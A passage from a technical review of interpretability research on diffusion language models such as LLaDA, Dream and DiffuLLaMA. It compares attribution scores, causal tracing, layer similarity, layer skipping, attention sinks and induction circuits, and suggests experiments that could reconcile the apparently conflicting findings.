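Kong and colleagues used an automatic method to describe the texts that most strongly activated each unit in layers 0–4, and listed the most common descriptions for LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA. In LLaMA-2, 2,821 units were labeled "descriptive adjectives" on the indirect-object task, and 1,012 received a label about numerical values on Countdown. DiffuLLaMA's largest categories had only 193 and 207 units. They infer that early layers in diffusion models are less specialized for the task.

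These units are single coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. A nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, which gives the neuron its own role, but the residual stream has no such step. Apart from the scales in layer normalization, rotating the stream's coordinates and adjusting the weights to match would not change the model's predictions but could change every label. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this and draw conclusions only from the totals in each category.

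The totals are hard to interpret too. DiffuLLaMA's largest category on Countdown, an arithmetic task, was "synonyms for happiness or joy". Its early layers may be general-purpose, or the method may have failed to describe them. Either way, the labels don't identify the computation that gives the early layers their high scores.

### What changed besides the objective

Each pair starts from the same weights, which rules out many differences in architecture and scale. But the conversion changed the training objective, made attention bidirectional, added denoising steps and trained the model on more data. Kong and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of the objective, the denoising schedule and the data.

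A fairly simple control would be to continue training LLaMA-2 on DiffuLLaMA's data with its original objective, which would isolate the effect of the data. Another would be to give it two-way attention as well, which would help separate the effect of attention from that of the other changes. Two-way attention alone could have a large effect on infilling, because only the diffusion model can use the text after the gap. The two models in a pair then differ in the information they have as well as in their circuits.

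Attribution also depends on the corrupted prompts, because EAP-IG assigns it only to activations that differ between the clean and corrupted runs. Changing several numbers in a Countdown prompt would create differences at many positions in the first block, while changing one name would create few. Kong and colleagues don't describe their corrupted prompts, so the choice of prompts could explain part of the contrast between tasks.

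### Prompt attribution layer by layer

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, used integrated gradients in a different way. They asked how much each position's activation at a given layer supports the answer. They studied DiffuGPT-M, a diffusion model with 355 million parameters and 24 blocks, converted from GPT-2 medium. Their method, DLIG, gives the activations at layer $\ell$ and denoising step $t$ the scores

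$$\mathrm{DLIG}^{(\ell)}_t=(a-a')\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial a}\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Here $a$ is the layer's output when the prompt is visible, and $a'$ is its output when masks replace the prompt but the generated tokens stay the same. $F_t$ measures how strongly the model favours the answer tokens, based on their log-probabilities. The score for position $i$, $s^{(\ell)}_t[i]$, is the sum of the entries at that position.

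Aswal and Hudelot first fine-tuned the model to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was strongly biased toward "yes", and was right on 90.8% of pairs with the same meaning but only 36.4% of pairs with different meanings. To test whether "yes" and "no" answers draw on the prompt at different depths, they added up the absolute scores of the prompt tokens at each layer, then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these totals. The average was 7.017 for "yes" and 7.014 for "no", so depth doesn't explain the bias.

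An average just above layer 7, the eighth block, looks early. The analysis covered every second layer from 0 to 22, so the average would have been 11 if total attribution had been equal at each of those layers.

Aswal and Hudelot found a different pattern in their reasoning task. Each prompt lists facts about invented categories, such as "every yerpus is a zumpus", and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. They measured how much each fact supported the correct answer over the wrong one. When the model answered correctly, the chain of facts leading to the answer had a share of the positive support 15 percentage points above chance. This concentration grew toward the later layers and faded over the denoising steps.

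When the model chose the wrong category, the share was still 13.8 points above chance. The model seems to find the relevant facts even when it fails to use them correctly.

### Why prompt credit can shrink with depth

Completeness helps explain how prompt credit can centre early while the relevant facts stand out late. For DLIG it means that

$$\sum_i s^{(\ell)}_t[i]=F_t(X_t,C)-F_t(X_t,\varnothing),$$

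where $X_t$ is the partly filled text, $C$ is the prompt and $\varnothing$ is the masked prompt. The right-hand side doesn't contain $\ell$, so the signed total is the same at every layer. But the sum on the left covers all positions, including those of the answer, whereas the depth measure uses only the prompt positions and ignores signs.

Suppose that showing the prompt raises $F_t$ by 6, and that there are two prompt tokens and one answer position. The scores could be:

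| Layer | Prompt token 1 | Prompt token 2 | Answer position | Signed total | Absolute prompt total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +7 | −2 | +1 | 6 | 9 |
| 12 | +3 | −1 | +4 | 6 | 4 |
| 22 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +6 | 6 | 1 |

The signed total stays at 6, but the absolute prompt total falls from 9 to 1. The weighted average layer is

$$\frac{2\cdot 9+12\cdot 4+22\cdot 1}{9+4+1}=\frac{88}{14}\approx 6.3,$$

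compared with 12 if the prompt total were the same at all three layers. The answer depends on the prompt equally throughout. What changes is that attention has moved the information from the prompt positions to the answer position.

Attribution to the prompt must decline somewhat because no attention moves information between positions after the last block. At that point, a position can receive attribution only if the model reads a prediction from it. DiffuGPT-M reads each token's prediction from the position before it, so only the last prompt position can still receive attribution.

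An average near layer 7 therefore indicates roughly when information leaves the prompt, but it is weak evidence of where the model works out the answer. This decline affects the reasoning measure less, because that measure is a share of the support that remains on the facts. Aswal and Hudelot present DLIG as a first check that takes little compute, and say it measures what an output is sensitive to, not the circuit that produces it.

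The same explanation doesn't directly apply to Kong and colleagues' results. Edge attribution normally adds scores over all positions, so information that has moved to the answer can still count toward the scores in later layers.

### Tracing facts across layers and steps

Interventions can test whether early activations matter without relying on gradients. Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, adapted causal tracing to LLaDA-8B-Base, a diffusion model with 32 blocks that its developers trained from scratch. They fine-tuned it on invented author biographies and added noise to a fact's subject, as Meng and colleagues did, but restored the subject's clean activations at one layer $\ell$ and one denoising step $k$. The effect on the correct answer $o$ at a later step $k'$ is

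$$\mathrm{TIE}(\ell,k,k')=\log p_{k'}(o\mid\text{restored at }\ell,k)-\log p_{k'}(o\mid\text{corrupted}).$$

On average over eight facts, the effect was largest for the residual stream in blocks 9 to 20, at the second and third of eight denoising steps. Restoring only an attention or MLP output had a much smaller effect.

The measure partly favours early steps. It counts only effects at later steps, so restoring the last step can't score, and restoring the subject after the model has filled in the answer may be too late to change it.

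Yao and colleagues contrast this band with the single early MLP that they say causal tracing finds in autoregressive models, but the two differ less in depth than this suggests. LLaDA's band runs from about 28% to 63% of its depth, and Meng and colleagues found the largest effect at the subject's last token about a third of the way through GPT-2 XL. The residual stream also had a larger effect there than MLP outputs.

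They then edited the residual stream at block 20 to make the model forget 40 facts. At the strongest setting, the log-probability of those facts fell by 83 nats, but the log-probability of facts the model was supposed to keep also fell, by 54 nats. Given what Hase and colleagues found about editing, even a more selective edit would only weakly support the tracing result.

Facts in LLaDA have their largest effect in the lower-middle and middle blocks, well above the centres of attribution at blocks 4 to 5 on Countdown and infilling. The studies differ in method, task and training, so they don't contradict each other. But they give no reason to think that diffusion models in general do most of their computation in the first few blocks.

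### What the early blocks could be doing

None of these studies identifies the computation behind the high early scores on Countdown and infilling. The known functions of early layers suggest several explanations, but all are inferences.

The first possible explanation is that the early blocks combine the prompt's tokens in both directions. In a diffusion model, every number in a Countdown prompt can attend to all the others from the first block on. The heaviest edges are consistent with this. On Countdown, ten of Dream's 30 heaviest edges run from the embeddings to heads in the first block, compared with one of Qwen's. DiffuLLaMA has nine such edges and LLaMA-2 has three.

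Detokenization and previous-token heads could contribute. But autoregressive models also need to join fragments, so detokenization alone wouldn't explain why the centre moves.

Another possibility is that early attention distinguishes the masked positions, which all start with the same embedding. This would matter more with 12 masks than with one, and would fit the later centre of attribution on indirect objects.

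If the clean and corrupted prompts have masks at the same positions, the mask embeddings don't differ, so EAP-IG scores the edges out of them as zero. The keys and values of changed prompt tokens can contribute to a score when a mask attends to them, but the queries at the masks can't. Two of the first-block edges on each diffusion model's list lead to queries, so their scores must come from positions with visible tokens. At those edges at least, the heads seem to relate visible tokens to each other.

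Some of the credit in DiffuLLaMA's list may have a less interesting explanation. The second block's MLP is the source of 15 of the 30 edges, and 12 of these lead to queries or keys in the next few blocks. In Llama 2 7B, this MLP writes the massive activation that makes the first token an attention sink. When Kong and colleagues decoded its output in DiffuLLaMA, they found the same unrelated fragments on all four tasks, led by "sierp" and "kwiet". The fragments also appeared in LLaMA-2 on both tasks with a published list. We would expect this if the MLP's output were mostly a fixed vector that helps determine where later heads attend.

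A vector that was identical in both runs would receive no attribution, so this explanation holds only if the corrupted prompt changes the vector's size or the positions where the MLP writes it. Measuring this MLP's output at each position in both runs would show whether it does.

Larger gradients near the input could also raise the scores of early layers. This could explain why early attribution is high. But both models in a pair have the same basic design, so it would not explain why early attribution is higher in the diffusion model unless diffusion training had some further effect.

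Patching could separate these accounts. Researchers could run two Countdown prompts with different numbers and copy the activations after the third block from one run to the other, first only at the visible tokens and then only at the masks. If only the visible-token patch changed the answer, the early blocks would mainly be preparing the prompt. If the mask patch changed it, the blocks would already have moved the numbers, or part of a plan, to the answer positions. Repeating this at every block would also show how much the answer depends on the early computation. Attribution can't establish that, especially since other tests suggest that some of LLaDA's early layers are redundant.

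## Similarity, skipping and attention in diffusion language models

Skipping several early layers does surprisingly little harm to LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch, which suggests that it doesn't depend heavily on them. But in Dream and DiffuLLaMA, attribution scores on Countdown and infilling centred on layers 4 to 5, which suggests that early layers matter. These results seem to conflict, but they come from different models and from methods that measure different things.

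### Early layers that barely turn the residual stream

In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) compared LLaDA with the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B and with Dream, whose training started from Qwen2.5's weights. For each token, they calculated the cosine similarity between the residual stream after each layer and after the next, then averaged over tokens and prompts.

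In LLaDA, the similarity stays above 0.95 across layers 1 to 13 (in the paper's numbering), then varies more and is lowest in layers 24 to 31. Qwen2.5 and Dream have no such plateau. Their similarity dips in layers 2 to 6, and their curves stay close to each other throughout the network. Diffusion training therefore seems to have changed Dream's overall profile little.

A cosine similarity of 0.95 allows more change than it might seem. It corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, which a layer can produce by adding a perpendicular vector a third as long as the residual stream.

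### Which layers LLaDA can skip

Goel and colleagues tested whether the models need their most similar layers by skipping some of them during generation, without retraining. They chose the most similar layers first but never chose two adjacent layers. In LLaDA, most of the chosen layers were in the first 40–60% of the network, or roughly the first 13 to 19 of its 32 blocks.

The tests used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500) and two sets of programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). The table shows the average share of its original score that each model kept.

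| Layers skipped | LLaDA Instruct | Dream base | Dream Instruct | Qwen2.5 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 78% | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 93% | 65% | 29% | 43% |
| 6 | 92% | 17% | 4% | 5% |

Skipping six layers removes 18.75% of LLaDA's computation. The model kept 97% of its score on MATH-500, 94% on GSM8K and 93% on MBPP, but only 83% on HumanEval, so the paper's figure of over 90% holds for the average but not for every benchmark. When Goel and colleagues combined skipping with dual caching, another speed-up, LLaDA kept only 68% of its GSM8K score with six layers skipped.

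Dream's base version declined more slowly than Qwen2.5 Instruct when layers were skipped, which suggests that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more tolerant of skipping. But the instruction-tuned Dream is a closer match for Qwen2.5 Instruct, and it did worse with four layers missing.

The choice of layers mattered in LLaDA too. When it skipped six random layers, it kept 77% of its GSM8K score and 36% of its HumanEval score. When it skipped eight layers chosen by similarity, it kept 94% and 60%, but these fell to 40% and 8% when the selection rule allowed neighbouring layers to be skipped. LLaDA can therefore skip many of these layers separately but not several in a row, which suggests that neighbours can partly replace each other. Llama 3 8B showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale when researchers deleted two neighbouring layers.

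The plateau may also limit how many layers the model can lose. Its thirteen consecutive layers include at most seven with no two of them adjacent, so an eighth skipped layer has to come from outside it. Going from seven skipped layers to eight reduced the share kept by 10 to 19 percentage points on all four benchmarks. But on GSM8K the model kept 94% with eight layers skipped, as much as with four to six.

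*SimDiff* (2026) reports keeping over 91% of Llama 2 7B's performance after removing a quarter of its layers, so the collapse of Qwen2.5 doesn't show that autoregressive models in general need all their layers. SimDiff's method measures how much a layer transforms its input as well as how similar the input and output are. The benchmarks may differ in difficulty, but the result suggests that Qwen2.5's losses depend partly on how Goel and colleagues chose the layers.

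### One channel dominates the similarity

In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) found a reason why LLaDA's early layers look so alike. They compared LLaDA with Llama 3.1 8B, which has a nearly identical architecture. In LLaDA, one coordinate of the residual stream, channel 3848, is very large at every token position through about the first half of the layers. They call it a super-outlier, and at its most extreme it is five times as large as the next-largest outlier.

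One large shared coordinate can make two vectors look almost the same even if they differ in everything else. Suppose the outlier has the value 10 in both vectors, and the remaining coordinates form the vectors $u$ and $v$, each of length 1. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, the similarity is

$$\frac{10\cdot 10+u\cdot v}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}}=\frac{100}{101}\approx 0.99.$$

A layer could replace all the information in the other coordinates and still look redundant by this measure.

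When Conzelmann and colleagues left channel 3848 out of the calculation, LLaDA's layers became noticeably less similar. They were still more alike than Llama's, so the outlier accounts for much, but not all, of the similarity. Removing the largest channel from Llama's vectors barely changed their similarity. Dream again looked almost the same as Qwen2.5.

The outlier also weakens another of Goel and colleagues' conclusions. They found similarities above 0.9 between neighbouring tokens within each of LLaDA's first 16 layers, and they take this as a sign of global representations, which combine information from the whole text. But tokens that share a large value in one channel would be similar even if the rest of each vector held only local information. Repeating the comparison without channel 3848 would show how much of the similarity remains.

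The model can't work without the channel, even though the channel makes layers look redundant. On a small sample of GSM8K, removing it reduced accuracy from 83% to zero. LLaDA without the channel just repeated the word "buy" when asked how much a man must pay for 16 glasses. Removing the largest channel from Llama 3.1 8B reduced accuracy by only 4 percentage points.

Llama 2 7B also fails completely when researchers zero a few massive activations, so Conzelmann and colleagues go too far in saying that this fragility has no parallel in autoregressive models of similar size. The clearer difference is that the large values occur at one or two tokens in Llama 2 and at every token in LLaDA.

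They describe the super-outlier both as something like a constant bias and as an indispensable carrier of information. If the channel acts as a constant, setting it to its average over many texts should do little harm, as it did for the massive activations in Llama 2, but it should do more harm if the channel carries information about the text.

### Pruning and the case for overtraining

Conzelmann and colleagues also removed individual weights instead of whole layers, using a pruning method that protects the weights connected to the super-outlier. In one version they removed more weights from early layers, and in another they removed more from late layers. To remove half of all weights in the first version, they cut 58% of the weights in the first layer, with the share falling steadily to 42% in the last.

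At this level, removing more weights from the early layers than from the later ones raised LLaDA's score by 8.4% and lowered Llama's by 8.4%. LLaDA also had almost twice Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, although its accuracy was lower before pruning. When Conzelmann and colleagues removed 70% of the weights, however, LLaDA did better on question answering if the later layers lost more. They suspect that pruning had begun to reach the weights connected to the outlier.

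LLaDA was also more robust than Llama when each weight was stored with only three bits. Its GSM8K accuracy fell by 1.8%, compared with 64.7% for Llama.

Conzelmann and colleagues argue that LLaDA's early layers are redundant because they are overtrained relative to the other layers, with a few directions so strong that they dominate everything else. In autoregressive models, by contrast, researchers often attribute redundant late layers to too little training.

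The evidence comes from the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ for each weight matrix $W$, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. If $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, the Hill estimator is

$$\alpha=1+\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{k+1})}.$$

The Hill estimate of the power-law exponent is small when the top $k$ eigenvalues are far larger than the next one. With $k=2$, eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 1 give 1.3, while 3, 2 and 1 give 2.1. Under the theory that Conzelmann and colleagues use, a layer with a much lower exponent than the others is relatively overtrained. LLaDA's early layers have very low exponents, while Llama's exponents are fairly even across depth.

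This supports the idea that a few directions dominate LLaDA's early weights, but it is only indirect evidence that overtraining made them dominant. Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training would be a better test. If overtraining is the cause, the low values and the similarity between layers should develop together as training continues.

To check whether the results come from diffusion training, Conzelmann and colleagues trained a small autoregressive model and a small diffusion model, each with 160 million parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. The average similarity among the first four layers was 0.877 in the diffusion model and 0.818 in the autoregressive one. Among the last four layers, it was 0.787 in the diffusion model and 0.829 in the autoregressive one. The small diffusion model also did better when its early layers lost more weights.

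This comparison can't separate the effect of the diffusion objective from that of the attention pattern, because the diffusion model also had two-way attention. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* nevertheless says in its ICML 2026 abstract that the comparison isolates the objective as the cause. The small diffusion model had no super-outlier either, although its early layers were more alike and had low Hill values. Early layers can therefore be similar without an outlier, though an outlier can strengthen the similarity.

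### Attention that moves between positions

Autoregressive models usually direct spare attention to the first token, but in masked diffusion models, the positions that receive it can change between denoising steps.

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a different pattern of sinks in each of three models. LLaDA has several sinks in its early layers and usually only one or two in later ones. These sinks often form on punctuation, line breaks and mask tokens. In some heads of LLaDA's deepest layers, masked and visible tokens attend to separate sinks. In Dream, a sink often starts at the rightmost mask and moves left as the model fills in tokens, most clearly in early layers. MMaDA, a text-and-image model trained from LLaDA, has mostly fixed sinks.

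Rulli and colleagues tested whether the models need these sinks by stopping tokens from attending to them in every layer and head. The table shows the resulting accuracy on GSM8K.

| Sinks blocked | LLaDA | Dream | MMaDA | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

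They suggest two reasons why diffusion models tolerate blocked sinks. Two-way attention gives the model other positions to use. The model also fills in only the tokens it is most confident about, so if blocking a sink makes some predictions uncertain, it can leave those positions masked until a later step.

The test may also have been milder for the diffusion models. Rulli and colleagues identified sinks from the previous denoising step and blocked them in the current one, so a sink that had just moved would not have been blocked. Many sinks stay in place for several steps, so this probably explains only part of the difference from Llama.

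Sinks in diffusion models may still matter for performance. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports consistent improvements from replacing a moving sink with a special token that stays in one place. LLaDA can do without its usual sink in the short term, but a more stable one might improve its performance.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, call these changes of position attention floating. In LLaDA's first block, several positions received strong attention at once. In one example, the position receiving the most attention moved from about 17 to 34 and then to 46 as the model filled in its answer. In the last block, fewer positions received strong attention, and they were different from those in the first block. About 90% of the tokens that attracted this attention were newlines or end-of-text markers.

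To see how this changes with depth, Dai and colleagues split each attention score into the lengths of the query and key and the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$q\cdot k=\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta.$$

In the early layers, scores are spread out, with no clear difference between the favoured tokens and the rest. The difference is largest in the middle layers, where both length and angle favour structural tokens such as newlines. After about layer 20, only angle still favours them, and words with more content receive higher scores. Heads that retrieve relevant words from a long text are also mostly in the middle and late layers.

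In Dai and colleagues' results, early attention is mostly diffuse, and the preference for structural tokens peaks in the middle of the network. This differs slightly from their summary, which says that shallow layers attend to structure and deep layers to content.

They also think that floating attention helps diffusion models use information from retrieved documents. Adding these documents raised LLaDA's average score on knowledge tasks by 25.7 points and Dream's by 13.2, compared with 7.4 for Llama and 9.6 for Qwen. But these models differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't test whether changing the floating attention changes performance.

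Diffusion models may not use all parts of a text equally well. Dai and colleagues found that the location of the relevant document had little effect on accuracy, but *Masks Can Be Distracting* (ICLR 2026) reports that performance depends heavily on how close the relevant information is to the masked position. It also reports that adding extra masks at the end makes the models worse at using the context. Two-way attention gives a model access to distant text, but training may still lead it to rely more on nearby words.

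### Induction from both sides of a mask

Researchers have worked out in much more detail what the first two blocks of a small diffusion model do. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained autoregressive and diffusion models with one to three attention layers and no MLPs, then tested them on 256 random tokens followed by an exact copy. To restore a masked token, the model had to find the same position in the other copy.

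Suppose the token A stands between X and Y in one copy, and the other copy has a mask between X and Y. The diffusion model restores A in two steps:

1. In the first block, one head copies the token on the left into each position, and another head copies the token on the right.
2. In the second block, induction heads attend from the mask to the position with the same neighbours and copy the token there, which is A.

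If we ignore position and the smaller contributions of other heads, the vectors after the first block are

$$h_{\text{mask}}=m+e_XP+e_YN,\qquad h_A=e_A+e_XP+e_YN,$$

where $m$ is the mask's embedding, and $P$ and $N$ are the combined value and output matrices of the previous-token and next-token heads. An induction head that matches the left neighbour can then use the term

$$(e_XP)\,W_{QK}\,(e_XP)^\top,$$

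which is large when X is to the left of both positions. Another induction head can do the same with Y.

An autoregressive induction head needs an earlier block's output only for its key, because the current token is visible and can supply the query. In a diffusion model, every mask has the same embedding, so the first block's attention must also provide information for the query.

Ablations support this account. The induction score measures how much the repetition raises the log-probability of the correct token. In the two-layer models, the score was about 3.5 to 3.9 nats, and removing the main previous-token or next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 2.5 nats. Catruna and Radoi also built prompts in which the left neighbour supported one answer and the right neighbour another. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and removing one of the two heads shifted the prediction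 toward the answer supported by the remaining head.

The diffusion models' advantage came from having context on both sides. The two-layer diffusion model scored 4.39 nats with both sides visible but 2.23 with only the left neighbours visible, compared with 3.46 for the autoregressive model. Almost all of this benefit came from the two nearest tokens on each side.

The first block also computes something about the whole text. From a single position's vector after the first attention layer, a linear probe could estimate the fraction of tokens that were masked, with an $R^2$ between 0.82 and 0.91. From the embeddings alone, it could not. A head could compute this quite simply. If it attends equally to every position and a fraction $\rho$ of them are masks, its output before the output matrix is

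$$\rho\,v_{\text{mask}}+(1-\rho)\,\bar v_{\text{visible}},$$

which changes steadily with $\rho$. Catruna and Radoi copied the direction that represents the masked fraction from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one. This made the model less certain, as a heavily masked text does, and recovered about 40% of the difference in uncertainty on average. The model therefore uses the estimate, which tells it roughly how far the denoising has progressed.

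These models are far smaller than LLaDA, and random tokens lack most of what makes language predictable. Nobody has yet shown that LLaDA or Dream uses the same circuit. The circuit also can't fully explain the early attribution on Countdown, where the answer starts as a run of 12 or 13 masks. Most of these masks have only other masks beside them, so their neighbours can't identify a matching position until the model fills some in.

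### Why credit and redundancy can coexist

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different models. The early attribution was found in Dream and DiffuLLaMA, which are converted autoregressive models, while the redundant early layers were found in LLaDA, which is not converted. Dream's early layers lack LLaDA's high similarity, and Dream fails when six layers are skipped, so its attribution results don't contradict what Goel and colleagues found in that model.

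The experiments also removed different parts. Kong and colleagues zeroed the early components that ranked highest for Countdown, while Goel and colleagues skipped the layers that seemed to change the residual stream least. A model could contain a few essential early components and many dispensable ones. Even within LLaDA, the plateau could include layers that the model needs, as the damage from skipping neighbouring layers shows.

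Credit can also differ from damage when two components do the same job. Suppose two heads each contribute $a=b=1$ to an output

$$F=\min(a+b,\,1).$$

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each head a score of 0.5. But removing either head leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough. A researcher who removes them one at a time would therefore call both redundant.

The opposite can happen when an activation is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, because Kong and colleagues' method then assigns it no attribution. LLaDA's super-outlier may be an example. Removing it reduces accuracy to zero, but it would receive almost no attribution if it barely changes between prompts.

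Yao and colleagues found that restoring clean activations in LLaDA's blocks 9 to 20 had the largest effect on recalled facts. Some of the layers that LLaDA can skip lie in the same range. The two results are compatible because the residual stream can carry information past a layer that the model doesn't need.

### Conflicts that remain

Dream resembles Qwen2.5 in some tests but not in others. Their similarity profiles nearly match, and both models fail when they lose several layers. But they share few of their highest-scoring connections on Countdown, and Dream can lose its main attention sink with little harm. These results are compatible because a similarity profile measures how much each layer turns the residual stream, but not in which direction, so two models can have the same profile and compute different things. This doesn't explain how diffusion training changed Dream's attention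 so much while leaving the profile almost the same.

The attribution results on infilling are also inconsistent. A more detailed version of the paper by Kong and colleagues reports that Dream's centre of attribution is near layer 4 with three denoising steps, but near layer 10.6 with two or four, which is much closer to Qwen2.5's 13.7. This difference is unexplained, so the large early shift on infilling is less certain than the one on Countdown.

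That version also describes the corrupted Countdown prompts, which raise the target by one and shuffle the other numbers. Shuffling creates differences at several positions in the first block, which could raise the early scores. But the autoregressive models received the same changes and had much later centres, so shuffling can't be the whole explanation.

The largest gap is that no study found so far applies all these measures to the same model and task. The table shows which results exist for the three main diffusion models.

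| Measure | LLaDA | Dream | DiffuLLaMA | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of neighbouring layers | Very high in early layers | Close to Qwen2.5 | No result | Goel and colleagues |
| Average score kept without six layers | 92% | 17% (base), 4% (Instruct) | No result | Goel and colleagues |
| GSM8K accuracy without the top sink | 0.75, from 0.76 | 0.79, from 0.82 | No result | Rulli and colleagues |
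| Centre of attribution on Countdown | No result | Early | Early | Kong and colleagues |

The most informative next step would be to complete the measurements for LLaDA on Countdown. Researchers could calculate the attribution scores, measure layer similarity with and without channel 3848, and skip each block in turn on the same prompts. If the early blocks had high scores but LLaDA still performed well with any one of them skipped, skipping them in pairs would show whether they can substitute for each other. If their scores were low, the early attribution in Dream and DiffuLLaMA would more likely come from converting an autoregressive model than from diffusion training in general.
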